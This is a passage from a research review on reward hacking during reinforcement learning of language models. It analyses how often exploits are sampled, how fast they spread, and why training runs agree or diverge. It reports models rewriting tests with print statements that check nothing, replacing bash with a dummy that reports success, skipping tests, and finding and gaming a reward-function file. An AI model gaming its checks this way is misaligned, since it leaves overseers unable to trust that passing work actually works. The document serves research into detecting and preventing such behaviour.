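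All five runs moved in the same direction. On average, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was actually correct fell to 2.2%. By the end, 97.2% of responses were hacks, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across seeds. Runs from a second checkpoint, which started with 49.2% hacks, ended with 98.3% and a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The seed made almost no difference even though these training runs were tiny, with 320 responses compared with 51,200 in the first LeetCode experiment.

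Runs from the same starting models can also consistently move away from hacking. Moya and colleagues added a correction that uses the true labels of some accepted responses to steer the update away from hacks. When every accepted response was labeled, correctness rose and hacking fell in all ten runs, five from each checkpoint. Average correctness reached 97.2% in the runs from the first checkpoint. The starting models therefore did not make hacking inevitable. Results were consistent across seeds because each training recipe pushed strongly in one direction.

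To explain when hacks take over, the paper analyzes an idealized version of training without random sampling. Let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses respectively. The hacked share grows exactly when

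(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct responses. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because hacks contribute more to the update when they make up more of what the checker rewards. If the first term is negative, the two terms cancel at some value of q. The hacked share shrinks below that value and grows above it, at least while the directions stay the same.

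Simulations with small policies varied only the starting value of q, the hacked share, and kept the initial acceptance rate at two thirds. When q started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout training. From 0.3, it rose for a while and then fell, and from 0.1 it rose for as long as the simulation lasted. The starting mix alone can therefore change the outcome. These simulations follow the exact gradient, so they can't show two runs of the same recipe diverging because they drew different samples. But they suggest that a run starting close to the balance point could cross it after a few lucky or unlucky samples, while a run starting far above it would need a great deal of luck to fall below it.

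### What separates agreement from a split

The counts only partly support the conclusion that runs agree when the exploit is common at the start and split when it is rare.

| Recipe | Hacks before training | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Digit task, second checkpoint | 49.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Digit task, first checkpoint | 39.1% | 5 of 5 |
| LeetCode, harder problems | about 0.09%, including failed attempts | 10 of 10 |
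| LeetCode, easier problems | same model and loophole | 6 of 10 |
| LeetCode, harder problems, exact screening | about 0.09%, including failed attempts | 4 of 10 |

The third row doesn't fit, because every unprotected run found the exploit and came to rely on it even though it appears in fewer than one in a thousand answers. Part of the reason is the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.09%, a step with 256 rollouts contains 0.23 hacks or attempted hacks on average, which adds up to about 18 over 80 steps even if training doesn't raise the rate. Not all of them earn a reward, but the exploit was still easy to sample by the measure that matters, which is how often it turns up over the whole run.

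The last two rows differ from the third mainly in what happens after sampling. Easier problems give a successful hack less of a reward advantage over the other answers. Screening removes the hack's reward, so the exploit can be reinforced only indirectly, through correct answers that also replace the tests. In both cases the model could still find the exploit, but training reinforced it less strongly, and some runs learned to hack while others did not. The 90% accurate penalty fits the same pattern. Under that penalty, the average reward is 0.8 for a hack and 0.5 for a wrong answer, while *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* puts an average honest attempt at about 1.25. This ordering is roughly what one would expect of a recipe under which some runs hack and others do not.

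A better rule is that all runs hack when the exploit turns up often enough during training and reinforcement clearly favors it, and none do when either condition clearly fails. In between, some runs hack and others don't. The DoorKey results also fit this rule.

The evidence for this as a general rule for language models is thin. All of the runs counted here used small Qwen models, and the digit task differs from LeetCode in so many ways that the agreement can't be attributed to the starting rate alone. Moya and colleagues similarly note that changing the mix of examples between their two checkpoints also changed what the model had learned about the task. Small counts can also mislead, since a recipe that hacks in 70% of runs would still produce five hacking runs out of five about 17% of the time. The nearly identical final rates in the digit task make that explanation unlikely there.

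The unprotected LeetCode runs also agree partly by design. The researchers wanted a setting where hacking appears reliably, and they found that the problems had to be hard enough for it to appear within a reasonable number of steps. Anyone testing countermeasures has to make the same choice, because when a recipe produces hacking only occasionally, detecting a countermeasure's effect takes far more runs. Recipes on which all runs agree are therefore probably more common in published experiments than in ordinary training, where nobody picks problems for how reliably they produce hacks.

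## How an exploit is first sampled

Reinforcement can act on an exploit directly only after a rollout has earned reward with it. Let p be the probability that a single rollout does so. If p stays constant, all of N independent rollouts miss the exploit with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation works well when p is small, and Np is the expected number of finds.

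The LeetCode runs had 51,200 rollouts, 256 per step. At Qwen3-4B's baseline rate of 0.09%, which includes failed attempts, a step has a 21% chance of containing the exploit. Ten steps in a row miss it about 10% of the time, and twenty about 1%. Even if only a fifth of the attempts earned the reward, practically every run would find the exploit. With rarer exploits, runs begin to differ:

| Rate per rollout | Expected finds in 51,200 rollouts | Runs with at least one find | Pairs of runs in which only one finds it |
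|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 46 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1.02 | 64% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 9% |

Two runs are most likely to differ in whether they find an exploit when the expected number of finds per run is 0.69, at which point half of all runs find it. For runs of this size, at least one pair in ten differs only if the exploit's rate is between about one in 17,000 and one in a million. Longer runs shift this range toward rarer exploits. With ten times as many rollouts, practically every run would find the one-in-50,000 exploit, and 40% would find the one-in-a-million exploit.

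The rate p depends on how often the model produces the exploit and how often the reward check accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure the two factors separately. They train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rollouts in a step, multiplied by the share that show the pattern and by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If 1% of 256 rollouts consist of a lone "{", a judge that accepts it on 63% of problems will reward it about 1.6 times per step, while one that accepts it on 0.4% will reward it about once in a hundred steps.

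### When the rate is not constant

Every update changes the policy, so p can drift before the exploit is first sampled. The expected number of finds is then the sum of the expected numbers for each step, and the rest of the formula stays the same. If an exploit starts at one in 50,000 and p stays constant, 64% of runs will find it. That share falls to 29% if p halves every 50 steps, and rises to more than 99% if p doubles every 50 steps.

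Training tends to make a behavior rarer if the rollouts don't contain it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyze this for rare correct answers. For a single problem, let μ be the probability that a rollout earns the reward, and let τ be the part of μ that comes from the rare behavior. GRPO gives a push only if the group contains both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. In a group of N, the chance of such a push without any example of the rare behavior is

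(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no rollout shows the rare behavior. The other two subtract the chances that every rollout succeeds in a common way or that every rollout fails. The paper is about correct answers, but the formula also applies to exploits because they earn the same reward. With an overall success rate (μ) of 20%, a 0.09% chance of the rare behavior per rollout (τ) and 16 rollouts, the formula gives 96%. Nearly every visit to the problem therefore reinforces only common solutions, which tends to make other answers less likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

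When Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using groups of eight answers, its average success rate on math problems at the first attempt rose from 10.9% to 37.3%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.5% to 64.1%. Exploits might become rarer in the same way. They can also become more common, because all of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one kind of answer can make another more likely. In the LeetCode runs with perfect screening, for example, rewarding correct solutions that contained a test function also made hacks more common.

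An exploit can also be much more likely on some tasks than on others. Suppose that it appears in 2% of the answers to one of the 992 LeetCode problems and never on the rest, an average of about one in 50,000 answers. A run that cycles through the set reaches that problem three or four times in 200 steps, with 16 rollouts each time. The chance of sampling the exploit at least once is 62% with three visits and 73% with four, close to the 64% for an exploit that is equally likely on every problem. However, the run can sample it only at those three or four steps, whereas an equally likely exploit could appear at any step.

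The sampling temperature also affects p. The software divides the model's raw score for each possible next word by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes rare words rarer. If the word that begins an exploit has a 0.1% chance against a single alternative at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 reduces this to about one in a million, and a temperature of 1.25 raises it to 0.4%. Some training setups also exclude the least likely words, which can make an exploit impossible to sample. Lyu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not exclude any words. A baseline rate is a good guide to the first steps of training only if the experimenter measures it with the sampling settings used in training.

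### Twenty-six kinds of exploit

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training runs in which little reward hacking emerged. The group built a testbed called djinn with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own vulnerable checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. In one harder exploit, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can swap those inputs for cases with known answers. Every problem also contains a hint at its exploit, written to look like a specification, a log or an error message.

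EleutherAI's researchers mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, and different settings and mixes of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In their example run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

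This is surprising because the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to hack in every unprotected run of the LeetCode experiment. The results may differ partly because the LeetCode loophole works on every problem. Suppose instead that each of 26 exploits works on one problem in 26 and appears in 0.09% of the answers to those problems. A run of 51,200 rollouts would still contain about 46 hacks, but fewer than two of each kind. No single exploit would get much reinforcement, so hacking could only become common if reinforcing one exploit made the model more likely to try the others.

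Qwen3 models seem to seldom try exploits unprompted, even when they are able to find them. In a separate experiment, models trained directly on examples of 13 exploit types were tested on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. A test of ability alone would have made the two models look equally likely to discover hacks in training.

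EleutherAI's follow-up, *reward hacking indicators*, tracked how often GPT-OSS-20B used each kind of exploit while it learned from examples of other kinds. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning, so it can show which exploits come easily to a model but not how soon a reinforcement learning run would find them. The first checkpoint produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four kinds did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later, and these later exploits were generally more complicated.

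The earliest exploits often looked accidental. For 35 of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had thought about the problem in an ordinary way and happened to write code that the checker wrongly accepted. If the same is true in reinforcement learning, a run can discover an exploit without the model planning one.

Complicated exploits are less likely to happen by accident because several steps have to occur in the same rollout. If each step has a 5% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a three-step exploit appears on average once in 8,000 rollouts, and almost every run of 51,200 rollouts finds it. Only 27% of runs that long find a four-step exploit, and fewer than 2% find one with five steps. The odds also depend heavily on how the policy drifts during training, which can make a step more likely by rewarding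 it for an unrelated reason. If the chance of each step doubles to 10%, the share of runs that find the four-step exploit rises to 99%.

### Easy finds and a missing one

Two larger models found their first hacks fairly easily in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, on varied coding environments with loopholes, without teaching the models about the hacks beforehand. Teaching a model about hacks first can speed up the search considerably. In *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), nearly every run hacked within 10 to 15 steps after the model had read invented documents about reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov also report, secondhand, that Anthropic had a very hard time getting Claude to find hacks without such documents or prompting.

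In one environment, the researchers varied the tests from task to task so that no single hack would work on every task. Both models still found a universal hack by replacing programs such as bash, which runs the test commands, with a dummy that always reports success. This didn't become the most common hack in either model, although the researchers think it might have with more training.

Kimi never found a hack in SWE-Fixer, a set of software repair tasks in which a model can configure the testing software to skip all the tests. The researchers suggest that this may be because Kimi hacked less often than GPT-OSS at the start and because they had trouble finding good training settings for it. They also acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds, and another run might have found the hack. They don't say how many SWE-Fixer rollouts Kimi produced, so its failure doesn't put an upper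 limit on p.

Tests of the finished models show how one unlikely step can make an exploit rare. In a maze environment, a model could search the file system, find the file with the reward function and notice that it was easy to game. The models rarely searched, but when they did find the file, they exploited it successfully. The later steps were easy, so the chance of the whole exploit was roughly the chance that the model would start searching.

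### When one find is not enough

A single reward may be too weak to make an exploit last. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their model before training, and only 19 matched any of the 14 nonsense patterns they searched for. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts should contain about eight matches. In one run without planted patterns, the model produced five, and none of the patterns became common. The judge in that run accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, so some of the five may well have earned a reward, but the effect was too small to last.

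In other runs, the researchers planted the patterns by adding examples to the model's earlier training. Each pattern that passed the threshold for exploitation in these runs had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The threshold was a rise of five percentage points in the share of test answers that used the pattern successfully, in two evaluations in a row. The counts include rewards given after a pattern had already begun to spread, so fewer may be enough to start the spread.

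The number of successes an exploit needs to take hold also affects how much runs differ. If it needs one, 73% of runs get it when the expected number of successes is 1.3, and 50% when it is 0.7. If it needs 100, more than 99% of runs get them when the expected number is 130, and almost none when it is 70. Luck in sampling averages out over many successes, so it can most easily make runs differ when an exploit is very rare and needs only one or two.

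### Task order and group size

The order of tasks can make a difficult exploit easier to find. Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum to encourage exploration and changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some sooner than others. A model that has learned to hack in an easy environment may also try to hack in a harder one. If this raises the rate of an exploit in the harder environment from one in a million to one in 10,000 per rollout, the share of runs that find it within 51,200 rollouts rises from 5% to 99%. EleutherAI proposed testing the reverse by removing the easy opportunities to hack and leaving the difficult ones.

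Deng and colleagues report that presenting problems from easy to hard makes hacking worse, and that more rollouts per problem make it start earlier. Both results concern onset, so they don't show whether the runs sampled their first hack earlier or hacking spread faster afterward.

Under the simple formula, group size affects discovery only if it changes the total number of rollouts. With 16 problems per step, raising the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem quadruples the total and raises the share of runs that find a one-in-50,000 exploit from 64% to 98%. Using only four problems per step with groups of 64 keeps the total at 256 rollouts per step, so the expected number of finds stays the same. But each find may have a larger effect on training, because on a problem where nothing else earns the reward, a single hack has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of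 64.

Group size also affects what happens to an exploit before it is first sampled. In the earlier example with μ = 20% and τ = 0.09%, the chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare behavior is 32% for two rollouts, 96% for 16 and 40% for 1,024. Groups of two often produce no update because both rollouts earn the same reward, and very large groups usually contain the rare behavior. *BroRL* (2025) also concludes that updates from larger groups do less harm to correct answers missing from the sample.

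The training runs by Plyusov and colleagues show a similar pattern. After training in groups of two, Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.0% of the math problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% for groups of eight and 70.1% for groups of 32. If exploits behave like rare correct answers, middle-sized groups would be the most likely to suppress an exploit before a run finds it. None of these experiments tested this on exploits, and the group size most likely to suppress one would depend on how rare the exploit is and how often the model solves the problem honestly.

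## How reinforcement makes a rare exploit dominant within a few steps

Each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, so an exploit can grow for a long time while barely noticeable, then come to appear in more than half of all rollouts within a short stretch of training.

### The growth curve

Suppose a model can't solve a problem honestly, and the reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing. If one of G rollouts hacks the check, the average reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so that rollout has a normalized advantage of √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of 16. If eight of the 16 hack, each has an advantage of only 1. Each hacking rollout is therefore reinforced less when the hack is common, but the total advantage of the hacking rollouts is larger (8 instead of 3.9).

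The simplest model of the loop follows p, the share of rollouts that hack, over training steps t:

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)

The constant k stands for the strength of the reinforcement. The factor p is there because an update can reinforce only the hacks that the policy samples, and the factor 1 − p because a hack stands out only against rollouts that fail. Under this rule, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by the same factor at every step, and the time from a starting share p₀ to one half is

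ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/k.

With p₀ = 0.09%, the baseline rate in the LeetCode experiments, and an assumed k of 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Step | Share of rollouts that hack | Hacks among 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 20 | 4.7% | 12 |
| 30 | 27% | 68 |
| 40 | 73% | 187 |
| 50 | 95% | 244 |

The exploit reaches half of rollouts after 35 steps but stays below 5% for the first 20. A different k would stretch or compress the curve, but the exploit would still spend 58% of the time it takes to reach one half below 5%. Someone who reads 20 random rollouts at step 10 has an 88% chance of seeing no hacks, while at step 30 about five of 20 would be hacks, so the change looks sudden even though the same rule applies throughout.

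Early luck mostly shifts this curve in time. Suppose a few lucky samples lift one run to 0.36% while another is still at 0.09%. The first run is then about seven steps ahead (ln 4 divided by k), and from there both follow a curve of the same shape.

### What GRPO's normalization alters

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that without this division, the average update increases p, the probability of earning the reward. With the division and very large groups, it increases 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is one half and 33 when p is 0.09%, so a small gain in a rare behavior raises the objective far more than the same gain in a common one. The effect is weaker in practice because groups are small, and most contain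 no example of a very rare behavior. With 16 rollouts, Davis and Recht's formula gives a slope of at most √15, or 3.9.

Davis and Recht also note that dividing by the variance instead would make the algorithm climb roughly the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This connects their result to the growth curve. Imagine a policy with only two possible answers, a hack and a failure, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds of the hack. Dividing by the variance then gives exactly dp/dt = kp(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives

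dp/dt = k[p(1 − p)]^(3/2),

and the time to one half becomes

2(√((1 − p₀)/p₀) − √(p₀/(1 − p₀)))/k.

Growth under this second rule is slower at the start. An exploit that starts at 0.09% stays below 5% for 88% of the time it takes to reach 50%, so its rise looks even more abrupt.

A similar factor appears in Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, who want to choose training problems that teach a model the most. They show that the size of GRPO's average update on a problem contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.03 at a success rate of 0.09% and 0.5 at one half. They also give the chance that a group produces no update because all its rewards are equal:

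p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For groups of 16 samples on a problem with no honest solutions, the chance that every sample gets the same reward, so that the group contributes nothing, is 98.6% when the exploit's rate is 0.09%, 44% when it is 5% and almost zero when it is 50%. Early growth therefore comes from occasional groups, and nearly every group contributes only later. Real models also have billions of parameters, and their optimizers rescale each update, so neither formula should hold exactly.

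Reinforcement may not raise the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that earn the reward, all the way to 100%. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates bring the success rate to a fixed point above the reference model's rate. If the checker has a flaw, hacks that exploit it count as successes along with correct answers, so the result does not show which of the two will become more common.

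### A hidden reward for a single word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly tests the growth curve. The company, which runs reinforcement learning for outside users, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps of 128 responses each. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest but did not mention that any story containing a particular word earned extra reward. The researchers repeated this with six words that differ in how naturally they fit the story.

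The last two columns of the table below show the times predicted by the two growth formulas. In each column, k is set so that the times for "forgotten" and "midnight" add up to the observed 29 steps.

| Word | Baseline rate | Steps to 50% | Using p(1 − p) | Using [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 21 |
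| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 38 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 47 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 67 |

The simple curve fits the two common words well but the rarer ones badly. Prime Intellect describes the relationship between baseline and time as flattening below 1%, but the times in the table rise more steeply there, apart from the small gap between "ocean" and "copper". The second formula fits much better, although it assumes groups large enough to contain the word, and a batch of 128 stories contains "Tuesday" only 0.2 times on average. Prime Intellect also doesn't specify whether its algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so the good fit may be partly luck. The two curves give very different predictions for rarer exploits.

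The baseline rates are rough estimates. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. A word found in one of 640 stories could have a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. If the true rate for "Tuesday" were 0.07%, which is within that range, the second formula would predict 100 steps. But counting error can't explain the simple curve's poor fit. "Ocean" would need a baseline of about one in 23,000 to take 44 steps under that curve, and a word that rare would almost never appear in three of 640 stories.

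Another possibility is that k differs between words. When the model learned to use "Tuesday", the frequencies of nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20. The model was writing a different type of story to fit the word in. "Copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. An exploit that requires the rest of the answer to change may spread more slowly than an equally rare one that doesn't. Deng and colleagues also found in their own coding experiments that a higher initial hacking rate did not always mean that hacking took off earlier.

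Prime Intellect reports one time per word and mentions no repeated runs. A second run with "copper" might have taken 35 steps or 60, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Repeating a run would have cost little, since the company says such an experiment costs less than a dollar. It also concludes that an exploit is never safe just because it is rare, which goes beyond the data. Even its rarest word should appear about once every five steps at the start, so the experiment doesn't cover exploits that a run may never sample.

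In further experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompt included explicit rules for the text. The share of responses containing "silver" stayed near zero, then rose to about one half in roughly 20 steps. If that rise started at 1%, the simple curve gives k = ln(99)/20, or 0.23, the same value that fits "forgotten" and "midnight". The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked no more than two steps from when the share passed one half. This is expected because a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

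### Competition with honest reward

The "silver" experiments also varied how much the model could gain by following the rules. The reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden reward,

where the visible score measured how well the response followed up to nine rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The hidden reward was 1 if the response contained "silver".

| Rules that counted | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
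|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the rules were too hard or because it already followed them. In another run, the researchers banned the letter "v", which should have blocked "silver", but the model adopted the word anyway. The ban made hacking easier because it ruled out so many ordinary words that the visible score stopped improving.

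Prime Intellect explains this as competition for the little information that each update can carry. Normalizing by the group's standard deviation would produce the same effect. Suppose w is 0.2 and one response in a group of 16 contains "silver". If all 16 have the same visible score, the word adds 4.1 to that response's advantage. If half score 1 and half score 0.5, the standard deviation is about four times as large and the word adds only about 1.0.

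The difference between 38 and 77 steps fits this account, but the smaller differences may be noise, since each row describes one run. The last two rows don't fit it well. The visible score improved less with seven rules than with all of them, so the word should have spread faster with seven.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, limited the reward from honest solutions more directly by training Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole. They used the same rewards and batch size as *Steering RL Training*. From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they usually wrote real checks that their own wrong programs failed, so these attempts earned little. After about ten steps, the models turned to honest solutions. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that check nothing,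 and this version became dominant. All five seeds of each model followed this pattern. Counting attempts would have given a high baseline rate for the exploit, even though it hardly ever worked at first.

To test whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking, Wu and Tang let at most C correct rollouts per step contribute to the update. As they lowered C from 50 to 10, the honest period became shorter and successful hacking became dominant sooner in both models. They don't report how many times they ran each setting, but the same trend across five settings and two models is unlikely to be due to chance. With easier problems and no cap, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return.

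A small extension of the growth curve shows why a cap matters so much. Let h be the share of hacks and s the share of correct answers, with equal reward for both:

dh/dt = kh(1 − h − s)

ds/dt = ks(1 − h − s)

The shares of hacks and correct answers grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Starting from 0.1% hacks and 20% correct answers, the model ends with about 0.5% hacks, because growth stops once no failures remain. If a cap reduces the reinforcement of correct answers to a tenth, the same starting shares lead to about 62% hacks.

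Hacks took over in the uncapped LeetCode runs even though they started at 0.09%, against about 20% correct answers. A likely reason is that the same fake test works on every problem, whereas code that solves one problem rarely solves another. Each reinforced hack then raises h across the whole training set, including problems where s is close to zero.

Easier problems delayed or prevented hacking in the LeetCode setting, but Prime Intellect's model adopted the hidden word "silver" fairly quickly when the visible task was trivial. The two settings reward hacks differently. A LeetCode hack earns the same 3 points as a correct solution, so a model that already solves the problem gains nothing by hacking. "Silver" earns reward on top of the visible score, so including it raises the reward for even a perfect response.

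### Jumps between model sizes and between seeds

"Abrupt" can also describe a jump between separately trained models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. In four of the nine cases, the agents' behavior changed sharply above a certain size and the true reward dropped. In one traffic simulation, agents controlled cars joining a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars instead of the average travel time. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast.

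Each size in such a comparison is a different agent with its own training run, so the jump doesn't show that any agent changed suddenly during training. It also may not mark a fixed threshold in size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many apparent thresholds arise because outcomes across random seeds have two peaks, with some seeds learning a skill and others not. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do this and a group that could not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful seeds mostly rose gradually.

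Suppose this share is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If we train one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights 80 times, then trained each copy further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around that level or higher. As in the DoorKey experiments, the seed mattered most in the middle of the range.

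*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the skill appears during training. It uses Pythia, a set of language models with saved checkpoints and ten seeds for each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the models that learned it, the probability of the right answer jumped between neighboring checkpoints, at a time that depended on the seed. The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model uses. Copying these patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump produced most of the skill.

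Neither study concerns reward hacking or uses reinforcement learning. In both, different seeds give the models different starting weights, whereas runs of a reinforcement learning recipe normally start from the same trained model and so lack this source of variation. The studies show that language models can change suddenly at unpredictable times, but not how often this happens with exploits.

### A sudden collapse that every seed repeats

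An abrupt change can also be almost perfectly repeatable. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied training in which some processors generate rollouts while others update the model. The rollouts come from an outdated copy of the policy, which the system refreshes every S updates. In some runs on math problems, the reward improves and then drops abruptly. They call this drop a collapse, and it is a breakdown of training, not reward hacking.

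The training runs used Llama-3.2-3B with S = 32 and three seeds at each of several learning rates. The seed changed both the order of the problems and the sampled answers.

| Learning rate | Updates before collapse, all three seeds |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 320 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁸ | none within 500 |

The researchers located each collapse only to the nearest batch of 32 updates, so seeds that collapsed in the same batch could differ by up to 31 updates. At the highest learning rate, the agreement between seeds is weak evidence because every collapse fell in the first possible batch. The agreement at 10⁻⁷ is impressive because all three seeds collapsed in the tenth batch. The average rewards before the collapse also agreed to within 0.02 per batch. The product of learning rate and collapse time is the same in the first four rows, so halving the learning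 rate doubles the time to collapse.

Song and colleagues attribute the agreement between seeds to a steady drift in the model's parameters, shared by all seeds. Sampling adds noise in random directions, but this largely cancels out over many updates, and each update in these runs used 2,048 rollouts. The model collapses once it has drifted far enough. An exploit that is already common could spread just as predictably, because every batch would contain many examples of it. It is much harder to predict when a rare exploit will first be rewarded.

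## Which sources of randomness make runs diverge

Changing the random seed usually changes several things at once. *WinDOM* (2026) trains small models to locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen. In its GRPO runs, the seed determines which 8,000 training prompts are drawn from a larger set and what order they come in, and it also seeds the random number generator used to sample rollouts. The initial model is the same, byte for byte. If two of these runs end differently, the final results alone can't show which of the three changes was responsible.

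### What a fixed seed controls

The table lists the sources of randomness in roughly the order in which they enter a run.

| Source | What a fixed seed controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random starting values of new weights | Nothing, if the software and the model file stay the same |
| Task order | Which tasks the model sees, and when | The order, if the program picks tasks by how well the model is doing |
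| Rollout sampling | The random numbers that select each word | The probabilities to which the program applies those numbers |
| Environment | Random events inside a simulator | Time limits and outside services |
| Hardware arithmetic | Nothing | The order in which the processor adds numbers |
| Timing | Nothing | Which rollouts finish first |

Initial weights matter a great deal for game-playing agents, whose networks usually start from random values. Language-model runs usually start from one trained checkpoint, so this source almost disappears. It returns in a smaller form with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Deng and colleagues use to train their models. LoRA freezes the checkpoint and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where BA is scaled by a constant. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the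 model behaves the same under every seed before training. But the first update can change W only in directions determined by the random matrix A, so two seeds can respond differently to the same rollouts.

A fixed seed makes rollout sampling draw the same sequence of random numbers, but each number may still be used for a different word. If all rollouts draw from one shared sequence, a single extra word in one answer can shift the numbers used for every word sampled after it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that avoids this by letting each request have its own seed.

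A newer version of the Atari software adds randomness to the environment by repeating the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one a quarter of the time. The LeetCode tests have no such built-in randomness, though a slow program might finish in time on an idle machine and time out on a busy one.

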